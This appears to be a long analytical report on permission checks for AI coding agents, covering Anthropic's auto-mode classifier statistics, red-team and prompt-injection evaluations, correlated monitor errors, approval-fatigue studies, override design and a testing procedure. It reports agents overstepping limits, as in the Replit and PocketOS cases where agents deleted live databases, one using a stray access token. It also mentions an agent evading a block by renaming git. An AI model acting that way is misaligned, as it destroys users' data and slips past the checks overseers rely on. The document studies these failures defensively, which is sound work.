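The 17%, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", is nine actions out of 52, with a 95% range of about 9% to 30%. The 52 actions come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The classifier may do better or worse on those.

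Suppose that agents take 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. The 10 is an assumption, and the real number probably varies a lot between users. Applying the rates for real actions gives these averages:

| | No filter | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 9,990 | 0 | 849 | 40 |
| Dangerous actions let through, out of 10 | 10 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

With both stages, the filter blocks about 48 actions, of which only 8 are dangerous. Five in six blocks are mistakes, even though the false-positive rate is 0.4%, because harmless actions are far more common than dangerous ones. If the misses are independent, there is about an 84% chance that at least one of the ten dangerous actions gets through (1 − 0.83¹⁰).

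The second stage prevents about 809 mistaken blocks and lets through one more dangerous action. A session would reach the limit of 20 blocks, when a person has to step in, after about 5,000 harmless actions with the second stage, compared with about 235 without it.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed dangerous action does. If each mistaken block wastes a minute, the second stage is worth having only if a missed dangerous action does less harm, on average, than losing about 13 hours of work. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous instead of ten, the threshold rises to about 130 hours. A mistaken block may waste less than a minute, since the agent usually finds another way without help, and that would favour the stricter first stage. A team whose agent works on a live database might reasonably accept more interruptions than a team whose agent edits a private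 website.

### Apollo's attacks and other outside tests

Anthropic built auto mode, chose these test cases and reported the results itself. It later brought in Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, for a two-week pilot. Anthropic reports that Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared a set that had succeeded. Anthropic then hardened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository is public. A push that would be routine in the team's private repository can be a leak in a public one.

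Apollo tested the new version on other attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. It caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The 7% miss rate includes attacks that Anthropic had studied. If the old version also missed 12% of the attacks Anthropic hadn't seen, the new one would miss about 8% of them, so the hardening seems to have worked on more than the studied attacks. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weak points.

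An earlier academic test had a much worse result. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests with a clear aim but an unclear target, reach or level of risk. The agent's attempts to carry them out included 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous ones.

Part of the reason is that 36.8% of the actions were edits inside the project folder, which the classifier doesn't check. When the usual command-line program for a clean-up task was missing, agents tended to edit the files that record the system's state instead, which had much the same effect. Even among the 160 actions the classifier evaluated, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

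Ji and colleagues say that their result does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. They also published it before the Apollo hardening. Still, it shows that an average miss rate can be a poor guide to the rate for one kind of work. A user who often gives vague instructions about servers might see a miss rate closer to theirs than to Anthropic's.

### Watching what a command does

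The text of a command may not show what it will do, however well a model reads it. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean && make`, which normally deletes the files left over from the last build and builds again. A separate project file lists what to delete, so the same command can delete some temporary files in one project and the source code and its entire history in another. A check that receives only the command can't tell these cases apart.

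The Caper system first runs each command in a sandbox without network access. It then gives a second model a short report of what happened, such as which files changed and whether the program read any passwords. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state and sends the agent the reason.

Wu and colleagues compared Caper with auto mode on 102 tasks in which a tool the user had asked the agent to run also deleted or overwrote something it shouldn't have. Each task also had a harmless version with the same request and command. The agent was a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, and the classifier was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so the results apply more to auto mode's design than to the product Anthropic's customers use.

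| Approval method | Harm in the 102 dangerous tasks | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper, in place of auto mode's classifier | 6.9% | 2.0% |

The runs without approval did not use Claude Code, so the first two rows are not an exact comparison. On 682 more varied tasks, harm occurred in 19.7% of runs without approval, 14.8% with auto mode and 10.0% with Caper instead. The gap is smaller than on the 102 tasks, which makes sense because Wu and colleagues built those tasks around the weakness that Caper addresses.

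Giving Caper's approving model more evidence helped more than a stricter check did. The model blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins when it received the whole conversation but no report of the effects, and 1.0% when it received the report.

Caper can only undo changes that stay inside the sandbox. It also observes only one run, and a program that behaves well once may behave differently later.

### Shared blind spots

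*Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) warns that layers of checks which fail for the same reasons give little more protection than one. Designers often add a second check assuming it will catch most of what the first one misses. This is true if the two checks' mistakes are unrelated. In that case, if each check misses 10% of dangerous actions, only 1% get past both.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write out how much the overlap matters. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the two miss rates, and let *ρ* be the correlation between the mistakes, which is 0 if they are unrelated. The share that both checks miss is

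*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Across 15 models that judged whether fixed claims were true, the correlation averaged 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Each judgment was read from the model's internal activity instead of its written answer. If each model misses 10%, the formula predicts that both models miss 4.2% for the same-family pair and 3.3% for the mixed pair, both far above the 1% expected if their misses were independent.

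In their data, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With a second method of reading the models, the share was slightly higher for different families. Taking the checker from a different family therefore seems to help less than choosing an accurate one. Judging claims is simpler than judging an agent's actions, but Yang found a similar overlap in mistakes about actions. Two models each missed 10.5%, and both missed the same 5.2%. If their mistakes had been unrelated, both would have missed 1.1%.

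Combining a check of form with a check of meaning worked much better. Yang's text patterns and one of the models together missed 1.3% of the dangerous actions, about the rate expected if their mistakes were unrelated. The advantage was smaller on a further set of cases, where every check missed most of the dangerous actions. Yang also couldn't establish why the models miss so many of the same actions. Some actions may be hard for any model to recognise as dangerous, which explained 32% to 62% of the overlap, depending on the method.

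Improving one check may not make the whole system safer. When Yang added patterns for cloud services, the patterns missed at least a fifth fewer dangerous actions. But at least three of the four models had already caught each of the newly matched actions, so the combined system was no safer. Designers should therefore measure how many dangerous actions get past all the checks together.

Better models may not solve this. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between models from the same developer. Auto mode normally uses one Claude model to check another, so if the agent reads "clean up" too broadly, the checker may too. The 17% should already include this effect, because Anthropic measured it on real mistakes by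 its agents, but the overlap in mistakes may change with each new agent or classifier.

### When the user's consent is unclear

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger, for instance that a force-push would overwrite history, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. It treated "clean up the PR" as permission, or applied the approval of one action to a similar one later. Anthropic reworded the classifier's instructions to fix this, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

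Other models make the same mistake. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which one model treated the words "please execute this" as enough authority and allowed every dangerous operation. Two others made the opposite mistake and demanded confirmation for some legitimate operations. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) reports that agents also overstep when a harmless request leaves out details, and that this happened with every model and product tested. A checker can't supply those details because it lacks them too.

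Anthropic now expects users to be more precise. According to its documentation, "you can force-push" does not lift a block. The user has to name the branch, and the approval normally covers one action. This puts some of the burden back on the user, but fairly safely, since a user who forgets to name the branch should get a refusal rather than lose the branch.

Auto mode stopped every attack in an outside evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, but a filter with that record may still fail against an attacker who keeps adapting to it.

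### Does an imperfect filter still help?

Anthropic replies to these objections that the classifier "doesn't need to be flawless to be valuable". The company compares auto mode with turning off approval requests, which leaves users with no protection at all. In the worked example, the filter reduces ten dangerous actions to fewer than two. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

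The reply is good as long as people don't give the agent much more freedom because the filter is there. By the earlier formula for risk compensation, a filter that stops 83% of dangerous actions does more harm than good only if agents attempt nearly six times as many. That could happen, since auto mode lets agents work longer without anyone watching. But in Wu and colleagues' 682 tasks, auto mode reduced harm by only about a quarter, and a third more attempts would cancel that.

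### What to leave to a filter

OpenAI's Auto-review, a similar filter for its Codex agent, checks fewer actions because those inside Codex's sandbox need no review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, of which Codex took 9,280 inside the sandbox. The other 720 had to go outside it, and the reviewing model approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

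In OpenAI's tests, the reviewing model caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. Trębacz and colleagues also found cases in which it could be misled, and they don't expect such filters to provide "deterministic guarantees". Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommends using auto mode in an isolated environment.

If a user tells Claude Code "don't push", the classifier treats that as a boundary and blocks pushes. But the boundary can be lost, because the classifier finds it by rereading the conversation before each action, and Claude Code may drop the message when it shortens a long conversation to fit the available space. For a "hard guarantee", Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which blocks matching commands in every mode.

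A deny rule matches the text of a command, though, so the agent that got around a block by giving git another name might get around this one too. Having the server refuse the push is safer because it works however the agent writes the command.

The team with the deleted branches could reasonably use a filter to look for suspicious code on the session's branch. The filter will miss some, but a colleague can still reject the code before it joins the shared version. The team shouldn't rely on a filter to protect the server's store of old versions. If the agent erased those versions, nobody could restore the work, so the agent should have no credential that gives access to the store.

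## Asking people for approval and letting them switch protection off

A colleague who reviews a branch before it is merged into the shared code has time to read it. Many agent products also ask for approval at a much busier moment, just before each command or file change. This request, called a permission prompt, shows what the agent is about to do, and the agent waits for a yes or no.

When Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026, it called asking the user to approve commands "a safe default". That is true when the user is away, because the agent waits and nothing happens. But a user at the keyboard wants the work finished, and the quickest way to continue is to press Yes, so the prompt protects an absent user better than an inattentive one. The user also has to work out what every command will do and whether they want that, perhaps dozens of times a day and usually while thinking about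 something else. A safe default should remove that burden.

### What approval rates can show

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's March account of auto mode, and 97% according to its August announcement. When the program presented plans for whole tasks, users rejected 39% of them. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex.

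The 97% approval rate for commands is weak evidence by itself, because most commands are harmless. If 10 actions in 10,000 are dangerous, as in the earlier example, a perfect reviewer who refused only those would approve 99.9%. A careful user and a careless one could have nearly the same approval rate. The figure for plans doesn't measure vigilance either, since people may reject a plan because they would do the job differently. But it suggests that users read plans and are willing to refuse them. Finding out whether people notice dangerous commands would require planting some among the commands they review.

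### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode's classifier, the second model that judges an agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

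The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a person reviewed every command the classifier let through, they would stop 6 more dangerous commands, raising the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Another 110 dangerous commands would pass both checks. The reviewer would also have to read every harmless command.

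The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed. A person and a model seem to find some of the same dangerous commands hard to recognise, as two language models do.

Reversing the order could be worse. If the classifier only flagged suspicious commands and left the decision to the user, users who behaved like the testers would approve 800 of the 937 dangerous commands that the classifier could have blocked by itself. Real users might do better, since they would see fewer prompts and know that each one was for a suspicious command.

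People also got worse as the session went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This loss of attention is called approval fatigue. Part of the decline may instead have occurred because the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest. But fatigue can't explain the low rate at the start, so reducing the number of prompts would not be enough to make people good at catching dangerous commands.

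The study has serious limits. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose. A developer whose company's database is at risk might read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which could have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also sells the product that won the comparison. The commands were clearly dangerous, and the classifier did much worse on the ambiguous requests that Ji and colleagues wrote. Still, the gap between 14% and 89% is so large that correcting for these problems would probably shrink it rather than reverse it.

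Anthropic's data from real work support the same conclusion, but less clearly. The company had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The model found harm that was as serious as deleting rows from a live database, and that the user had not explicitly requested, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people who work on live databases may prefer manual approval because their work is dangerous. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they would be misleading if the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in one mode than in the other.

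### What people say and what they approve

In an independent study, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed, and 20.6% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that prompts defeat the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

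But 76.6% also said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than others. If that were accurate, Anthropic's testers should have refused far more than 13.6% of the planted commands. The two groups may differ, but people are also poor judges of how careful they are.

Approval prompts sometimes leave out what the user needs to know, so reading them carefully doesn't help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming people's files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the user had approved a command without being able to tell what it would do. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows the script to run whatever code it contains. These reports can't show how often approval fails, because people don't file reports when it works.

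People do better when the prompts are few and clear. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. It attempted 18 actions, of which 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Every prompt described the action in plain language, including any amount or recipient. The participants worked under one of three arrangements:

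| Who decides | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model, which sends doubtful actions to the user | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Rules that the user wrote beforehand | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The tasks differ too much from those in Anthropic's study for a direct comparison, but 60% is much better than 14%. Some of the remaining 40% may not have been mistakes. The action people approved most often was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many of them may have welcomed.

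The second arrangement is a small test of the reversed order. The model sent all seven unrequested actions to the user for approval, and almost half still went ahead because a person approved them.

The result for written rules is more surprising. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so the rules settled little in advance. When prompted, these participants approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided everything. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the danger. Some caution is appropriate because Yan recruited part of this group later, without random assignment, and nobody was risking real money.

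### Redesigning browser warnings

Wang, Li and Tian argue that people must stay involved in agent security. They expect the objection that human approval can't scale, and reply that browser warnings once had the same problem and researchers improved them instead of abolishing them.

The warning in question appears when a browser cannot confirm a website's identity or its encryption is too weak. In 2014 Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, in *Improving SSL Warnings*, tested new versions on users of Google's Chrome browser:

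| Version of the warning | People who turned back |
|---|---|
| Old text, old layout | 30.9% |
| New text, old layout | 32.1% |
| New text, new layout | 58.3% |

The new text was shorter and had no technical terms, but it added only 1.2 percentage points to the share of people who turned back. Nearly all of the increase came from the new layout, which made the button for leaving bright blue and moved the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced". After Google released this version to everyone, the share who turned back rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later.

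People turned back without understanding the danger. In a separate survey, Felt and colleagues asked whether ignoring the warning might give the computer malware or let a hacker read the user's email. Of those shown the new text, 49.2% chose the right answer, about the rate expected from guessing. The researchers had wanted users to understand the risk before deciding, but had to settle for getting them to make the safe choice.

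This success may not carry over to agents. Most Chrome users saw at most one such warning a month, whereas a coding agent can produce dozens of prompts in one task. Chrome's designers also knew which choice to promote, since leaving the site is nearly always safe. For most permission prompts the right answer is Yes, so a bright blue No button would mainly hinder users. The Chrome approach should work for a few actions that are hardly ever right, such as deleting the user's home folder.

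### The change from asking to automatic checking

Anthropic responded to the evidence by changing the default. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode instead of asking about each action. In October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps on those plans. According to its current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, interactive Claude Code sessions now start in auto mode on every plan. People who had set a different default can keep it. Unattended runs start in manual mode, where the program refuses any action that would need approval unless somebody has allowed it beforehand.

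Jeroen Vonk, a practitioner who had already chosen to move all work to auto mode, worries in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (Vonk, 2026) that the new default also applies to "everyone who never thought about it". These users may not know that a model now approves commands for them. The program shows a notice the first time this happens, but people may skip it as they do other warnings.

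For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June, though not Claude Code. They object that the products tended to offer either frequent prompts or an automatic reviewer that users could barely inspect or control. Anthropic has partly met this criticism in Claude Code. Its documentation lists dozens of actions that the classifier blocks, and users can print the full rules and add to them.

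*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reran Ji and colleagues' 128 ambiguous tasks with Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the Chinese agent Qwen Code. The automatic checkers did better when they were given an explicit statement of what the user had authorised, but a request such as "clean up old branches" doesn't include one.

The new default may make this worse in one respect. According to Anthropic, auto mode nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. In the case of the deleted branches, the user needed the agent to ask one.

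### Is human participation indispensable?

Wang and colleagues give several reasons for this view besides the ambiguity of many requests. An attacker who can fool the agent may also be able to fool the model that checks it. A rule such as "read only files in this folder" expresses what the user wants directly, so no model has to infer it. Every product they surveyed also kept people involved in some way, and none relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe.

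The argument from industry practice is much weaker now that Claude Code has a model decide whether to approve actions by default and OpenAI's Codex offers a similar reviewer. The worry about attackers is still reasonable, even though the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode never reads the web pages and files where attackers plant instructions. The point about ambiguous requests has held up best, because most of the misses Anthropic examined came from the classifier misjudging the user's consent.

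But this is a reason to ask people what they want, not to have them inspect commands. Knowing which branches the team still needs doesn't help anyone spot a dangerous line in the fiftieth prompt of the afternoon. Wang and colleagues accept that approval as it works today turns users into "OK-button machines". They propose asking only about risky actions, and looking for ambiguities before the work starts, while the user is still thinking about the task.

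Their position is therefore compatible with most of Anthropic's evidence. For routine commands, automatic checking looks like the better default for most users. But it can't replace the user's knowledge of the task, so a product that stops asking users to approve commands should ask them better questions about the task.

### How often people switch protection off

A default can't protect users who turn it off, and users often turned off the old one. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule that let some shell commands (commands typed to the operating system) run without a prompt. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

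Many of these rules allowed more than the people who wrote them may have realised. A common type permits any command that starts with `python`. Although it names only one programming language, the rule allows practically everything, because a Python program can delete files, read passwords or contact a server.

As the check improves, sessions that bypass it account for a larger share of the dangerous commands that get through. Suppose 100 dangerous commands are spread evenly over all sessions, and a quarter of sessions have no checks. In the other sessions, people who performed like the testers would stop about 10 of the 75 commands, and the classifier would stop about 67. With the classifier, about 33 commands would still get through, 25 of them in sessions where the check was off, so improving the classifier further could stop at most about 8 more.

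This probably overstates the harm, since some people bypass the checks only inside a container, where the agent can do little damage. Auto mode may also reduce the number of bypassed sessions, because it removes the main reason people bypass the checks. The payroll company Gusto told Anthropic that it adopted auto mode because its engineers were growing tired of permission requests and moving towards bypassing the checks entirely.

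### Designing the override

Removing overrides isn't realistic, because people would write their own shortcuts. The designer can still decide how an override looks, how much it covers, who may use it, and which protections stay on afterwards.

Claude Code's main override is named `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. The name makes it hard to override the checks unknowingly and, like Rust's `unsafe` keyword, lets a reviewer find every use with a text search. But a quarter of sessions still bypass the checks, so the name doesn't deter everyone. The accompanying warning can't do much more, because the program stops showing it once the user has accepted it.

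An override should cover the case that prompted it and little else. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, when a user answers a prompt with "don't ask again", the permission covers only that shell command in that repository, or web fetches from that one site. The program offers the option only when the prompt can show everything the user would be allowing, so nobody can grant a broad permission by accident with one click. Users can still write broad rules by hand, as some have done for Python.

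A permission to edit files lasts until the session ends, but a saved permission for a shell command has no end date. A designer could let a saved permission expire after a month without use. The user would spend a few seconds on one extra prompt, and forgotten permissions would stop accumulating.

**Suspending broad rules.** In auto mode, Claude Code sets aside rules that would let any code run, such as the ones for Python, and keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a project's tests. The user's settings file doesn't change, and the broad rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode. Otherwise, commands that matched a broad rule would skip the classifier, and the new default would have done little for the many people who had such rules.

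Neither the agent nor a stranger should be able to switch off the agent's protection. A project downloaded from the internet can contain a settings file, so Claude Code ignores any project setting that bypasses the checks. On Linux and macOS, it also won't start in bypass mode for a user with full control of the machine unless it detects a sandbox. The classifier blocks the agent's attempts to start a second agent without checks or to operate Claude Code's own interface by sending it keystrokes. A company's administrator can disable bypass mode for everyone.

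Claude Code can list every permission rule and the file it came from. The list shows which protections are off now, but not who turned them off or why. A log of overrides would let a team find that out after an accident. Designers could also use the log to see which prompts people find intolerable. If half of all users write the same rule, the default probably needs to change.

Some actions are so destructive and so rarely intended that a protection against them can stay on when the user switches the others off. Even in bypass mode, Claude Code normally stops before it deletes the user's home folder or the root of the file system. In a terminal, if the user doesn't respond within two minutes, the program refuses the command and tells the agent what to do instead, so an unattended agent can carry on with other work.

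Since version 2.1.311, users can lift this block with a setting named `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`. The name may reflect how people get used to alarming labels, so that each new one has to be more alarming than the last. The setting works only in bypass mode, and the program reads it only from the environment in which the user starts it, never from a settings file that an agent or a downloaded project might have changed.

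The block also catches only certain delete commands, so a program could still erase the same folder another way. Anthropic therefore advises against treating it as a substitute for a sandbox. Deny rules also apply in bypass mode, but they have the same weakness, so preventing irreparable harm still requires a limit outside the agent's program.

### When to ask

By the earlier formula, a question is worth asking when *prH*, the average harm it prevents, is greater than *c*, the time it takes to answer.

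Suppose one routine command in 1,000 is wrong, users stop 13.6% of the wrong ones when asked for approval, and each request takes ten seconds to answer. Asking is worthwhile only if a wrong command wastes more than about 20 hours of work. Now suppose the agent is about to delete shared branches after a vague request. The chance that it has misunderstood might be one in five, and a clear question might let users stop 60% of the mistakes. Even if the user needs a minute to answer, asking is worthwhile when a wrong deletion wastes more than about eight minutes.

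The formula doesn't account for how every unnecessary question makes people less attentive to the next. A designer who adds prompts for harmless actions therefore also weakens the prompts that matter.

This favours asking rarely, mostly at two points. One is the planning stage, when the user is still thinking about the task and a wrong assumption has done no damage. The other is just before a step that nobody can undo, such as sending an email or changing a live database. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

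For the request to clean up old branches, the question could come with the plan:

> I can delete 14 old branches from your computer. Nine of them also exist on the shared server, and Priya changed two of those last week. Should I delete the shared copies too?

The user can answer this question without reading a command. It describes the effect of the action and states the fact most likely to change the user's mind. Ordinary code should supply the numbers and Priya's name, because an agent that has confused local and shared branches would also describe them wrongly.

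The user also needs a way to refuse part of the plan. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools distinguish rejecting one action from rejecting a whole approach. In Claude Code, a user who answers No to a prompt can add a comment, which the agent receives as the reason before continuing. Here the user might write "keep Priya's two". If the user doesn't answer, the agent should delete only the local copies.

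## Testing the defaults and learning from accidents

The designer of a coding agent may intend it to leave shared branches alone when the user doesn't answer, but a reviewer has to test whether the finished program does, because the manual and settings screen only describe what the maker meant to build. The reviewer has to act as both a careless user and a badly mistaken model to find out how much they can destroy.

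### A test procedure

A review can go like this:

1. Write down the harm to prevent, such as the permanent loss of a live database.
2. List the mistakes an ordinary user might make. Support requests and accident reports are good sources, and so is watching a few newcomers set the tool up. The list should include accepting every preselected option without reading it.
3. Install the tool on a clean machine, with invented data and accounts that nobody needs, and make each mistake on purpose. A developer's own machine won't do, because it has years of settings that new users don't have.
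4. Replace the language model with a short script that returns whatever the reviewer writes, and have it send the most damaging command that each tool accepts. If a second model checks the agent's actions, replace that too, with a script that approves everything.
5. Record what the script destroyed or leaked, whom that would have harmed, and how long it took anyone to notice. Then restore the data and time the restoration.
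6. Repeat each destructive action by every route the tool offers, such as its website, its command line and its API (the interface through which other programs send it commands).

The script saves a lot of testing. A model that deletes a database once in 10,000 sessions probably wouldn't do so in a week of trials, while the script does it on the first attempt. The result also stays valid when the supplier updates the model, provided the tools and permissions don't change.

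The results for a coding agent with access to a hosted database might look like this (the example is invented):

| The user's mistake | The script's output | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every default during setup | Deletes every file it can reach | One project folder, restored in two minutes |
| Leaves a token for the hosting account in an old file | Finds the token and deletes the live database | All data since the last separate backup, permanently |
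| Approves every request without reading it | Publishes the project on a public site | Private code leaks, permanently |
| Asks for a "clean-up" without saying where | Deletes the test database and the live one | Both restored within an hour from a copy the agent can't reach |

The forgotten token and the careless approvals both lead to harm that nobody can undo, so the reviewer should send this design back even if a real model would rarely write those commands. If the maker can't close such a gap without removing a feature that users need, the reviewer should state the remaining risk, and tests with real models must show that the harm is rare.

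Serious accidents often take two or three mistakes at once. Twenty possible mistakes make 190 pairs, which a script can try much faster than a person. Finding the worst output is harder when the agent has a command line, because it can then write any program. In that case, the reviewer can give a skilled attacker access to the sandbox and ask them to do as much damage as possible.

The scripted test can't show how often harm would occur. It also can't show whether the agent is useful, since a tool that refuses everything would pass. The next round therefore uses real models on ordinary work, mixed with traps such as a stray password or a planted instruction, and counts finished tasks as well as harmful actions.

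People outside the company should write some of these tests. Makers tend to test for the failures they have in mind. For example, OpenAI's release tests for GPT-4o didn't cover flattery, even though the company's rules discouraged it. An outside evaluator can write new cases and keep them secret so the maker can't adjust the product to pass them.

### No successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to run a test of this kind. It covered the versions of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex that were current on 17 July 2026. The evaluators used 72 scenarios with planted instructions and ran each scenario ten times. They had kept the scenarios from Anthropic. Outside a test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or the theft of private data.

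Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Forty-two attempts (5.83%) succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with the Auto-review filter.

The true success rate can be above zero even when no attempt in a test succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of no successes in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If none of 720 attempts succeeds, the true rate is probably below 0.42%.

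But ten runs of one scenario are not ten independent attacks. If a model recognises a fake invoice as a trick once, it will probably recognise it the next nine times too. Let *ρ* be the correlation between runs of the same scenario. The 720 attempts then carry about as much information as 720/(1 + 9*ρ*) independent ones:

| Correlation between runs | Equivalent independent attempts | Upper limit on the success rate |
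|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.3 | 195 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.2% |

The limit for auto mode in a new scenario is therefore nearer 4% than 0.4%, and even that assumes the new scenario resembles the 72. Trajectory Labs used attacks tuned on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, whereas a criminal would tune them on the product people use now.

The evaluation also shows little about how well auto mode works. With all permission checks bypassed, an average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so there was almost nothing left for auto mode to stop. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. In Codex's unrestricted mode, 19.03% of attacks succeeded, and OpenAI's filter, Auto-review, stopped about seven in ten of those. The figures are better evidence that OpenAI's filter works than that Anthropic's does, although a larger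 share of attacks still succeeded against OpenAI's product.

The comparison between the two companies also needs care because Anthropic paid for it and published it. Both products used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, which lacked the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. The 42 successes could all have come from as few as five scenarios. If they did, and the two products were equally good, all five would still involve the same product about one time in 16. Publishing the number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded would settle this.

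### Replit's database

Accidents expose flaws in defaults that nobody thought to test. After each accident, a reviewer can ask what the user did, what the model did, and which default would have prevented the harm.

In July 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. Nolan (2025) reports in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that the agent then apologised for a "catastrophic failure on my part".

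The freeze does not seem to have changed what the agent could do. Wang and colleagues trace the deletion to an overly broad configuration, which still let the agent write to live data, so the database was safe only if the model obeyed the freeze. Separating the development and live databases, as Replit did afterwards, would have protected the data even if the model ignored the freeze. A reviewer could have found the problem with a script before any customer did.

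### PocketOS and the access token

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings. On Friday 24 April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. It ran into a login problem and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database. It found an access token in an unrelated file and deleted the volume with one command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. The volume held the live database, so when customers arrived to collect their cars on Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of them.

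The founder of PocketOS published an account the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*), and Railway replied on its blog (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). They agree about the command, the stored token and the immediate deletion, but not about everything else:

| Question | Crane, for PocketOS | Abdelwahab, for Railway |
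|---|---|---|
| Could a customer limit a token's powers? | No, every token could do everything | Yes, to a workspace, a project or one environment |
| Did Railway make the token's powers clear? | No, there was no warning | No, the process didn't make the right choice obvious |
| What happened to the backups? | They were in the same volume and went with it | They only looked unavailable, and Railway also keeps copies elsewhere |

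Crane's claim about tokens seems too strong, since Railway lists three kinds narrower than the one PocketOS had. But none of the three is limited to managing domain names, the only job Crane had created PocketOS's token for, and a token for the live project might still have been able to delete the live database. On the backups, the outcome supports Railway, which recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reports. When Crane wrote, about 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether recovery was possible, and PocketOS was working from a three-month-old copy.

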